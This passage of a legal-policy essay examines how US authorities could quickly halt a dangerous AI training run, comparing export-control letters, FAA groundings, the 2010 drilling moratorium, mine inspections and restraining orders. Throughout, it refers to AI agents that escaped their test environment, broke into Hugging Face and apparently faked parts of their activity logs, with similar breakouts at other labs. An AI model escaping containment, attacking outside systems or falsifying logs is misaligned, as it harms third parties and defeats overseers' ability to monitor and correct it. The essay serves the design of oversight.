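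Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Legion dropped the case once its access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the government can claim again that it is.

No court suspended the letter during the 18 days it was in force, but that is weak evidence that it was lawful. Nobody sued for the first 11 days. Anthropic had much to lose from a long fight because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A halt to training might face even fewer challengers, since customers wouldn't notice it. If the developer preferred to negotiate, an order with a poor legal basis could last as long as the talks.

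### Could such a letter stop a training run?

A letter about the weights of a model in training would have a firmer legal basis than the June letter. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay also accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. BIS could therefore act in a day to bar a developer from letting foreign nationals handle the weights without a licence.

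Training itself is not an export, though. If the chips are in Texas and everyone with access to the weights is a US citizen or permanent resident, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. The developer could comply fully with the letter and keep training.

The June letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer could probably identify the foreign nationals on a training team and remove their access within hours, because it has far fewer employees than customers and US employers must check that each new employee is allowed to work in the country. The remaining staff might be able to continue a run already under way, since that may take fewer people than designing it did.

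Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights might shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June shutdown similarly cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. In the worst case, a letter could remove safety researchers from a dangerous training run without stopping the run.

A training run would be more vulnerable if part of it took place in data centres abroad, because the developer would have to send weights out of the country, which is an export in the ordinary sense. A letter could stop that part of the run. The developer might then move that work to the United States, and the delay would depend on how many spare chips it had there.

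The Export Control Reform Act does give the Commerce Department some control over what Americans do, even when they export nothing. In October 2022, BIS used this power to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. But the power covers only certain activities, mainly those involving weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military or intelligence services. To use it against a domestic training run, the government would have to make a weaker argument than any Lutnick needed in June. It would have to claim that Americans building a model for an American company were assisting a foreign military or intelligence service, perhaps because spies might steal the weights.

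The government could also use a letter as leverage. If it blocked a developer's existing products, the developer might agree to pause training to get the block lifted. Anthropic's promises about future models show that this kind of bargaining can work. But the developer would then be stopping by agreement, and only after talks had ended. The June talks took 18 days, which is long enough for a short training run to finish.

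### Federal review before release

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The NSA runs classified benchmarks under the order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before a model is released and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use.

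The executive order creates no power to stop anything, and it expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits for developing or distributing AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). Training is part of development, so an official who wanted to halt a run would need authority from elsewhere.

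Every major US frontier developer already had a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI when SecureWorld published *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Some assessments covered unreleased models, and developers sometimes reduced the safeguards so that testers could look for dangerous abilities. This testing gives the government its best chance of spotting a danger before release, but developers decide when to hand over a model.

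After the June letter, it became harder for developers to refuse to take part in the voluntary system. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request, and by early July it was holding daily technical discussions with officials about a wider release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

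OpenAI could legally have refused in June. The government would then have had to send another letter and defend the same untested claim that access is an export. Anthropic has less freedom to refuse, because Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to reimpose the controls on it. But Kessler spoke of limiting the dissemination of models, and the 30-day window opens when a developer is preparing a release, after most of the training is over. OpenAI itself chose to pause training both times. If a model became dangerous halfway through training, the executive order would not require its developer to tell the government or stop training.

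## Immediately effective agency orders: grounded aircraft and the 2010 drilling moratorium

Congress has empowered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to order airlines to stop flying an aircraft immediately and to hold any hearing later. No US agency has that kind of power over AI training. The FAA grounded the US fleets of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and both groundings lasted until the agency ended them. In 2010, the Interior Department used a comparable power to halt deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, but a judge blocked the order in less than four weeks.

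### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive about the aircraft's flight-control software, which could force the plane into a dive if a sensor gave faulty readings, according to Business Jet Traveler. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

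The FAA did not ground the aircraft immediately. Its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), dated March 11, informed other countries' regulators that the agency had sent staff to help with the investigation. The FAA received the first flight data that day but had trouble interpreting it. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* quotes a later finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that FAA officials wanted more detailed data before deciding. Meanwhile, regulators in dozens of countries grounded the plane, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

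Some of the FAA's own engineers in Seattle wanted to do the same. One estimated that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. An official said this analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to KION. But the engineer hadn't finished the analysis, and managers never reviewed it because detailed flight data was missing.

Better evidence arrived on Wednesday, March 13. Wreckage showed how the Ethiopian plane's controls had been set just after takeoff, and refined satellite tracking showed its flight path. Both resembled the Lion Air crash. Boeing recommended a grounding that day, and President Trump announced one in the afternoon. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported the news by 3:06 pm Washington time, about three and a half days after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA filed the order for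 publication at 5 pm.

Officials spent nearly all of that time deciding. Once they had evidence they trusted, the legal work took hours at most. The order fills about two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Counting from the Lion Air crash, however, the grounding took 135 days. A single crash can have many causes, so there was a case for waiting in October. That case was weaker after November 7, when the FAA knew that one bad sensor could put the plane into a dive. The agency issued a warning instead and did not ground the plane for another 126 days. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in June 2026, when they investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue.

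### What made the order binding

The FAA relied on 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets its administrator issue "immediately effective orders" to meet an emergency related to safety in air commerce. The administrator must determine that the emergency exists and requires immediate action, but does not have to take public comment or ask a judge first.

In the FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), acting administrator Daniel Elwell found only "some similarities" between the accidents that warranted investigation of a possible shared cause. He did not claim to know why either plane had crashed. This is probably the most useful part of the precedent for an AI regulator, because researchers may need months to work out why a model misbehaved, and a law that required them to prove the cause first would rule out a fast halt.

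An airline that flew the plane despite the order could lose its operating certificate. Small businesses and most individuals who did so faced a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order.

Elwell's order also let planes already in the air finish their journeys, though they could not take off again. Airlines could get permits for flights without passengers, for example to reach a repair base. An order to halt AI training would need similar exceptions, because engineers might have to save the weights before shutting down, and investigators might need to run the saved copy under controls to find out what had gone wrong.

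Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it, and had to file directly in a federal appeals court. Most challenges to government action start in a trial court, where one judge can suspend an order nationwide. In an appeals court, a panel, usually of three judges, reviews the agency's reasons using the record the agency compiled. The appeals court can still suspend the order, but challengers can't seek out a sympathetic trial judge.

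The order stayed in force for about 20 months. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), issued on November 18, let the plane return once operators had met the agency's requirements. A directive requiring repairs before the next flight replaced the order for planes already in the US fleet. The halt had given the FAA time to write a permanent rule.

The inspector general found that waiting for detailed data was normal for the FAA but, according to NBC San Diego, recommended that the agency document how it makes urgent safety decisions. Fast legal powers don't help much if an agency refuses to act on a rough estimate of a 25% risk, and most early evidence about a dangerous AI model will be rougher than that.

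### The DC-10 and the passengers' lawsuit

Forty years earlier, the FAA had moved more slowly, and passengers had gone to court to force it to act. On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus 2023), a history of the FAA, traces the agency's response almost hour by hour.

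The FAA began with partial measures. Investigators found a broken bolt from the pylon, the structure that attaches an engine to the wing. On May 28, the agency ordered airlines to inspect the pylons or ground their planes, and the next day it demanded more thorough inspections. Most of the 138 American DC-10s were soon flying again. By early June, investigators suspected that some airlines had cracked the pylons by using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, a shortcut the manufacturer had advised against. The FAA then ordered further inspections of planes whose pylons had been removed and refitted.

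The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold insurance and memberships to travellers, asked the FAA on June 1 to ground all the planes. It got no answer, so it asked a federal court in Washington for a temporary restraining order (TRO). The first judge refused, saying that grounding the planes before anyone knew the cause would have an "absolutely tremendous" impact on travellers.

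The association tried again, and on June 5 Judge Aubrey Robinson granted the order. Robinson thought passengers risked irreparable damage while "all the airlines lose is money", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. He addressed his order to the FAA, not the airlines, and barred the agency from allowing DC-10 flights until it had identified the cause and acted on it. The FAA's lawyers asked for a chance to defend their approach. At 9:30 that evening, the agency learned that Robinson had put the order on hold until a hearing the next day, so the order had not stopped any flights.

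About an hour and a half later, FAA officials heard that mechanics had found cracks in planes that had already passed inspection. The cracks had apparently formed without any use of a forklift. The officials telephoned the administrator, Langhorne Bond, who was in London. Bond decided at 2:20 am Washington time to ground the fleet, and lawyers worked through the night on the order. A spokesman said that nobody had ever grounded so many aircraft, and that the agency wanted to be "damn sure that what you're doing can't be overturned in court". Time reported that a regional director handed the order to the manufacturer's president in Los Angeles at 3:48 am, or 6:48 am in Washington. This was less than eight hours after the news of the cracks and 12 days after the crash.

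The court had therefore ordered a grounding a day before the agency did. It's hard to tell how much this influenced Bond. He attributed his decision to the new cracks, and the timing supports him. But the FAA would also have had to explain those cracks to Robinson that morning, and once it had grounded the planes, it withdrew its objection to his order. When the FAA was ready to let the planes fly in July, the order required it to wait another 24 hours, according to *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*.

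The FAA was partly wrong about the evidence that prompted the grounding. After looking at maintenance reports, it concluded that mechanics had caused those cracks after all. The halt was still useful, because investigators used the time to examine the whole fleet. They found loose, failed or missing pylon fasteners on 31 aircraft, and errors in the safety analysis the manufacturer had submitted to get the plane approved. The FAA lifted the grounding on July 13, after 37 days, and required repeated inspections from then on.

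### Unlawful, but only two years later

Bond lost the part of the legal argument that concerned foreign planes. On June 6, he had also banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace through an emergency regulation, without public comment. European regulators designed their own inspection programme and cleared their planes to fly on June 19, but the FAA refused their request to let the planes into the United States.

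Several European airlines asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the ban, the first of them on June 27. Sixteen days later, the FAA lifted both the ban and the domestic grounding, and it argued that there was nothing left to decide. The court disagreed, and Robb (1981) explained in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* that such a short order would usually expire before judges could rule on it, and that the FAA might well do the same thing again.

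Robb then held that the ban had been unlawful. The Chicago Convention, an aviation treaty, requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates unless the certifying country's requirements fall below an international minimum. Bond had never claimed that European requirements fell below it. Congress had told the FAA to follow U.S. treaties, and the agency's general safety powers didn't override that instruction.

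The FAA cited another article of the treaty, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. Robb read it as covering dangers on the ground that would affect every aircraft, such as those in a military zone, and concluded that it did not let a country exclude one model because of doubts about its design.

The decision did not affect the grounding of American DC-10s. The FAA promised in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) to apply the treaty's certificate rules to foreign planes in the future.

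The foreign airlines won in 1981, but the ruling couldn't restore the flights they had lost in 1979. The government had argued that they could have obtained a quick ruling while the ban was in force. Robb answered, quoting an earlier case, that a court "more often than not will decline to grant emergency relief". An emergency order can therefore achieve its purpose even if it is later ruled illegal, as long as no court suspends it in the meantime. A government that wanted to halt one training run for five weeks might accept the risk of such a ruling. Making a habit of this could be dangerous, though, because an agency with nothing to fear from a late ruling has little reason to check its authority before acting.

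### Why the hearing can come afterwards

Due process normally means that a company can respond before an order takes effect. If the FAA wants to suspend an airline's certificate, the airline can ordinarily keep flying until the case is over, according to the congressional auditor GAO. In an emergency, the FAA can ground the airline immediately, and the airline can contest the order afterward.

Courts have accepted agency orders that take effect immediately. In January 1974, a plane belonging to a small airline, Air East, crashed in Pennsylvania and killed 12 people. The FAA later revoked the company's certificate without notice or a prior hearing. *Certificates-Emergency Revocation* describes how a federal appeals court upheld the law that let it do so. In a later case, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the risk to passengers justified immediate revocation, as long as the certificate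 holder got a prompt hearing and could then go to court. It added that an appeals court could review whether there had been an emergency.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association*. The Court allowed inspectors to close surface mines without a prior hearing when they found an immediate danger to the public, partly because mine owners could get a quick review afterwards.

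An AI developer would probably also fail if it argued that it deserved a hearing before a halt, provided the danger was serious and a hearing followed soon enough. But a later hearing can be of little practical use. The DC-10's maker appealed the grounding on June 15, as the law required before it could sue. A judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the accident investigation agency, opened the hearing on July 2. The board stopped it at lunchtime that day, and the case became moot when the FAA lifted the order.

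Congress tried in 2000 to give pilots a faster way to contest emergency revocations of their licences. According to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, 24 people applied in the first six months and none succeeded. The sample is small, and some applicants may have had weak cases. Still, reviewers seem reluctant to overrule a safety agency in the first days of an emergency, when it knows more than they do.

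An AI statute could avoid long waits by requiring the hearing within a few days, which would also make the emergency power easier to defend in court.

### The drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. President Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to recommend safety measures. Salazar finished his report on May 27 and the next day ordered a six-month halt to the drilling of new deepwater wells. The order applied to 33 rigs that already had permits. It came 38 days after the explosion, much longer than the FAA took to order either grounding.

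Salazar could rely on the offshore drilling statute, which provides for the suspension of any operation that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. That standard is at least as specific as the FAA's. The challengers' best argument was that he hadn't shown why this order was the right response.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7, and shipyards and other service companies joined two days later. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing on June 21 and blocked the moratorium the next day, 15 days after the first complaint and 63 days after the explosion. None of the companies that sued operated a rig, but losing contracts when their customers stopped drilling was enough of an injury to let them sue.

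In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, Feldman (2010) applied the Administrative Procedure Act's test for arbitrary decisions and could not find a rational connection between the facts and Salazar's decision. Salazar's report described what had gone wrong on one BP rig but didn't analyse the danger from the 33 others, most of which had passed a government inspection since the explosion. Salazar showed no sign of having considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety requirements. He also hadn't explained how long those requirements would take to put in place, so the moratorium's six-month length had no clear basis.

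Even the definition of deep water was inconsistent. The report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet, while the notice to drilling companies set the threshold at 500. Government lawyers defended the lower figure in court partly by saying that drilling in more than 500 feet of water requires floating rigs, but Feldman wasn't persuaded. In any case, a court judges an agency on the reasons it had when it acted, and lawyers can't supply better ones later.

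The report's summary implied that seven engineers had reviewed and supported its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts the department had consulted said publicly that they opposed a blanket six-month halt. The draft they had seen proposed a narrower halt. Feldman called the summary misleading and trusted the rest of the report less because of it.

Feldman then weighed the harm on each side. The service companies employed more than 11,000 people, and some rigs might leave the Gulf for other parts of the world. He accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh such losses, but he thought this one probably wouldn't survive a full trial. An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium while the case continued.

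### Salazar's second attempt

On July 12, 20 days after the injunction, Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another. The new order defined the halt by equipment instead of the 500-foot limit. It covered wells that used a blowout preventer (the set of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency) on the sea floor or on a floating rig, and was to end by November 30.

Salazar also gave fuller reasons in a long memorandum. He argued that companies had not shown they could drill safely in deep water, that nobody had yet contained the BP blowout, and that the spill was using up the ships and equipment that a second disaster would require. The last two points made his case much stronger. Feldman had objected that one faulty rig doesn't prove that the others are faulty, but if nobody could contain another blowout, even a well-run rig was more dangerous than usual.

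The department lifted the second moratorium on October 12. Feldman later held the department in contempt for imposing it (ELR, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar*, 2011), but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012. Feldman's injunction (2010) barred enforcement of the May 28 order and the notice that implemented it. It did not expressly forbid a new order with new reasons.

An agency that loses in court can therefore try again, but it loses time. Salazar needed 20 days to produce an order that lasted.

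| Order | Disaster to order | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, US planes | 12 days | 37 days | FAA lifted it |
| DC-10, foreign planes | 12 days | 37 days | FAA lifted it; a court later ruled it unlawful |
| First drilling moratorium | 38 days | 25 days | Judge blocked it |
| Second drilling moratorium | 83 days | 92 days | Interior Department lifted it |
| 737 MAX | 3½ days | About 20 months | FAA replaced it with required repairs |

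### Why a fleet is easier to stop than an industry

A judge blocked only the slowest of the three agency responses, so haste alone doesn't explain the result. Feldman used aviation to illustrate the reasoning he rejected, asking, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for an environmental group that opposed the lawsuit, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause.

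Guest's example is closer to what the FAA does. All 737 MAX planes have nearly the same design, as the FAA noted in its order, so a fault in two of them was a reason to suspect the rest. The agency grounded those planes rather than every Boeing. Salazar's first moratorium order lacked a similar basis, because it treated all deepwater rigs alike even though they belonged to many companies and had different equipment and safety records.

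Boeing supported the 2019 grounding by the time it happened, so it was unlikely to sue. McDonnell Douglas fought the DC-10 order but had to go through the NTSB before going to court. Hornbeck took its challenge to the drilling moratorium straight to a trial judge. The case might have taken longer under aviation law's appeals process, even though Salazar's reasoning would have been just as weak.

An order against one AI model and its close relatives would resemble an aircraft grounding. After the Hugging Face hack, an agency could have pointed out that the other versions of OpenAI's research model came from the same training and might behave the same way. An order for every developer to stop reinforcement learning would have been more like the drilling moratorium. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which might have justified a broader order, but the agency would have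 had to compare the incidents and explain what the companies' models or test environments had in common.

### When the inspector is already there

Inspectors who see the danger themselves issue the fastest orders. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, federal inspectors must examine every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They can enter without a warrant or advance notice to the owner.

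The law requires a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger to order everyone out of the affected area immediately, except the people needed to deal with the problem. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The inspector decides how much of the mine is affected, and people must stay out until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The operator can appeal to an independent commission, but has to clear the area first.

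This removes most of the delay between danger and halt, because the official who learns of the problem also makes the decision and delivers the order, perhaps within minutes. The law also limits the order to the dangerous area, so a hazard in one tunnel need not mean closing the whole mine. In a data centre, the equivalent would be an order to stop particular jobs.

Such an inspector at OpenAI could have acted on the alert of June 27, 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but might not have chosen differently from the staff on call. A mine inspector can measure methane in the air and compare it with a known limit, but there is no comparable limit for how much unexpected network activity an AI model may produce. An inspector who stopped every odd training job would soon lose the developer's cooperation and would probably lose some appeals.

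### What an AI agency would need

The first requirement is a statute. The FAA, the Interior Department and the mine inspectors all had explicit authority from Congress to stop the activity itself. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic relied on a power over exports, which is poorly suited to stopping training inside the United States. An AI law could copy the aviation model by making orders binding as soon as they are issued, followed by a prompt hearing and then review in an appeals court. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to write a shutdown power into law.

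The statute would also have to set a standard for using the power. The "emergency" standard worked for the FAA partly because the agency already had detailed requirements for aircraft. When Bond suspended the DC-10's approval, he could say he had reason to believe the plane might not meet them. Frontier models don't need approval, so an AI agency would have nothing equivalent to suspend. Congress could instead list the kinds of evidence that justify a temporary halt, such as an escape from a test environment or a failed test for dangerous abilities. The list should include events in which nobody has been hurt. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that killed no one, Axios noted, while California's reporting law didn't apply to the Hugging Face hack largely because the harm was too small.

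Without inspectors, an agency would be slow to act even under a good statute. If an AI agency had learned of the hack only from OpenAI's announcement on July 21, and then acted as fast as the FAA did in 2019, its order would have arrived early on July 25, the same day OpenAI stopped all training related to the model. An agency with staff inside the company, or with direct access to its monitoring alerts, could have started weeks earlier.

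Inspectors would also help build the factual record, whose weakness undid the first drilling moratorium. Crash investigators had wreckage and satellite data that didn't come from Boeing, but most evidence about a training run is on the developer's own computers, and METR found signs that the agents in July had faked parts of their activity logs. An agency would need the power to copy logs and saved weights as soon as it suspected a problem, and preferably its own monitoring inside the data centre. Before issuing the order, it would have to record what it had seen, why it was stopping those particular jobs and what the developer had to do to restart them. The FAA did a version of this in two pages, so the paperwork needn't delay a halt by more than a few hours.

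## Temporary restraining orders: asking a judge to stop the work

Without an agency power like the FAA's, the government could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order (TRO). Anyone who disobeys one risks fines or jail for contempt of court. In 1979, ten days after officials first saw the text of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, the US government used a TRO to stop its publication. To stop a training run, the government would have to show that the developer was violating a law or a legal right, not just that the run looked dangerous.

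### What Rule 65 requires

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions in federal court. The government would start by filing a complaint that sets out its legal claim, along with a motion for a TRO and sworn statements from people who know the facts.

The sworn statements could be hard to get. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* made its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but can't vouch for personally. Such allegations are enough to start a lawsuit, but a judge deciding whether to stop something the same day will usually want a witness. The witness might be a government tester who had used the model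 or one of the developer's own employees.

The judge normally hears from both sides, even if the developer gets only a few hours' notice. Rule 65 allows a TRO without notice only if a sworn statement shows that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the developer can respond. The government's lawyer must also certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice and why the judge shouldn't require it. A frontier developer's lawyers could probably join a call within the hour, so most judges would insist on notice unless the warning would be dangerous, for example because somebody might copy the weights to a server abroad.

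A TRO issued without notice lasts 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for up to another 14 days for good cause, or for longer if the developer agrees. The developer can ask the judge to lift it after giving the government two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. Many courts apply the same time limits when both sides have had notice, so the government could expect to stop a training run for about 28 days before it needed a preliminary injunction. A developer can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately but usually can't appeal a TRO.

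A private party that wins a TRO normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, which would be valuable in a case about AI training because leaving thousands of chips idle could cause large losses.

The order must also describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without referring to another document. An order to "stop unsafe training" would be too vague.

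### The test for an injunction

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Judges apply much the same test to TROs. When the government asks for the order, the harm to it and the public interest largely overlap.

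*Winter* concerned the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California, which environmental groups said would injure whales. The lower courts had accepted that a strong case could justify an injunction even if irreparable harm was only possible, but the Supreme Court required the harm to be likely.

That is a difficult standard for AI, because a warning sign often shows only that serious harm is possible. If a half-trained model passed a test of hacking ability, the government would still have to explain why an attack was likely before the case ended. It would have a much better argument if the model's agents had already escaped and broken into another company. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is a little more flexible. It allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the law and the hardships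 tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour, but irreparable harm must still be likely.

### The hydrogen bomb article

On February 27, 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check the technical details. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) gives an almost day-by-day account of what followed.

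The department decided that much of the article was secret. Its top lawyer telephoned the magazine on March 1 and asked it not to publish. The next day, an official met the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages. On March 7, the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a TRO. The government sued on March 8. The first judge withdrew on March 9, and the case moved to another district, where Judge Robert Warren heard both sides and granted the TRO the same day.

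The court therefore took one day. Officials spent the other nine reading the article, negotiating and preparing to sue. They also didn't have to discover the danger, because the magazine had sent them the article. OpenAI, by contrast, took 12 days in July 2026 to link the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

Warren scheduled a fuller hearing for a week later, then moved it to March 26 at the parties' request so that they could file more evidence. The TRO stayed in force until then, 17 days in all. March 26 was also the deadline for the magazine's May issue. Warren proposed that five mediators try to settle the dispute and told both sides he would issue an injunction if either refused by 2 pm. He issued the injunction that day.

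Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He based his decision partly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of the press, but that could be put right later, while wrongly letting it publish might help cause a nuclear war.

A government lawyer could make the same argument about AI, because a developer can restart a paused run but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. But this reasoning could justify almost any order if the imagined harm is large enough. Warren did have evidence, in statements from the secretaries of state and defense and from the physicist Hans Bethe, who said that the article's design ideas weren't in the public literature. Even so, he noted that intelligent and patriotic experts had reached opposite conclusions,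 and he decided against appointing an expert panel because he thought it would only add opinions. AI researchers disagree at least as much about the risk from a given model.

Warren heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in private on June 12, but the injunction stayed in place. On September 16, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case the next day. *The Progressive* published its article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the restraint at six months and nineteen days.

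The injunction failed because it covered only the magazine and people working with it. An order against one AI developer would have the same gap, since a rival could train a similar model. Once somebody else had published the bomb's design, the injunction had nothing left to protect. A rival's training run, however, wouldn't make the first developer's model any safer, so a judge would still have a reason to keep the first run stopped.

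The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so Warren's decision is one trial judge's view, which other judges don't have to follow.

### Orders with and without a statute

The defendants in the *Progressive* case relied heavily on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. *The New York Times* began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War on June 13, and the Justice Department obtained a court order against the newspaper on June 15, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction on June 19, but appeals judges kept the restraint in place while the case continued. *The Washington Post* began its own series on June 18 and was soon under a similar restraint. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government hadn't justified stopping either newspaper.

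The *Times* had been unable to publish for 15 days. Several justices in the majority stressed that Congress had never authorised such injunctions. Warren called the presence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" between the two cases. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing restricted data on nuclear weapons when there is reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign country. A separate clause lets the government ask a court to prevent a violation.

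Warren also wrote that he would have granted the injunction without the statute, because the harm was likely to be direct, immediate and irreparable. He took this standard from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren's reasoning is the best authority for an emergency AI injunction without a new law, but it is not very strong, because no appeals court tested it and Stewart had voted against the government in that case.

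The West Coast ports dispute of 2002 shows how much a purpose-built statute can help. Shipping companies had locked out dockworkers at 29 ports. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president seek an injunction against a strike or lockout that would endanger national health or safety. The president must first appoint a board of inquiry and receive its report. George W. Bush appointed the board on October 7. On October 8, the board reported, the government went to court in San Francisco, and Judge William Alsup ordered the ports to reopen. A longer injunction on October 16 gave the two sides an 80-day cooling-off period, and they reached a tentative deal in November.

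Bush acted only after the ports had been closed for more than a week, but the statute specified the findings the lawyers needed and gave the judge clear authority to act on them. A similar AI law could require a short technical report from the government's testers before the attorney general went to court. If Congress wanted an easier test than the one in *Winter*, the law should also set that test explicitly, because the Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that judges must apply the traditional test unless Congress has clearly told them otherwise.

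### Looking for a federal claim

An injunction is a remedy, so anyone seeking one needs a legal claim, which Rule 65 doesn't supply. The oldest candidate for a federal claim is public nuisance, which is interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road.

The main precedent is *In re Debs* (1895). In 1894, railway workers led by Eugene Debs refused to handle trains that carried Pullman cars, and much of the rail traffic through Chicago stopped. The government requested an injunction on July 2 and got it that day. Debs ignored it and went to jail for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld his punishment, reasoning that the government could ask its own courts to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail, much as it could ask them to end a public nuisance.

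Government lawyers could argue that AI agents breaking into computer networks also obstruct interstate commerce. That argument might support an order to keep such agents off the internet, or to stop reinforcement learning in an environment they had already escaped. It wouldn't easily support an order against pretraining, because the model isn't acting on the outside world during that stage. Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it begins, but they generally require strong evidence that the harm is coming.

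Judges have also been wary of extending *Debs*. In 1980, a federal appeals court refused to let the government sue Philadelphia over police brutality because no statute allowed the suit. In 2021, the Justice Department relied partly on *Debs* to challenge a Texas abortion law. It sued on September 9, a trial judge granted an injunction on October 6, and an appeals court suspended that injunction two days later. An injunction halting AI training on the same basis could easily be suspended as quickly.

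The Atomic Energy Act is more useful as a template for a new law than as grounds for a lawsuit. Its injunction clause applies when a person has violated the Act or "is about to", so officials can act before any harm occurs. But an injunction under the clause requires a prohibition to enforce, and no federal statute prohibits training a dangerous model. The Act might apply directly in one narrow case, where a model could produce restricted data, which the Act defines to include all data on the design of atomic weapons. That might give the government grounds to block the release of the model's outputs or weights, but the developer could still train it in private.

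A victim might have a claim when the government doesn't. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets people who suffer certain losses sue for an injunction. Hugging Face could have tried this, but the law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI would have answered that nobody at the company intended the attack.

### What state attorneys general can ask for

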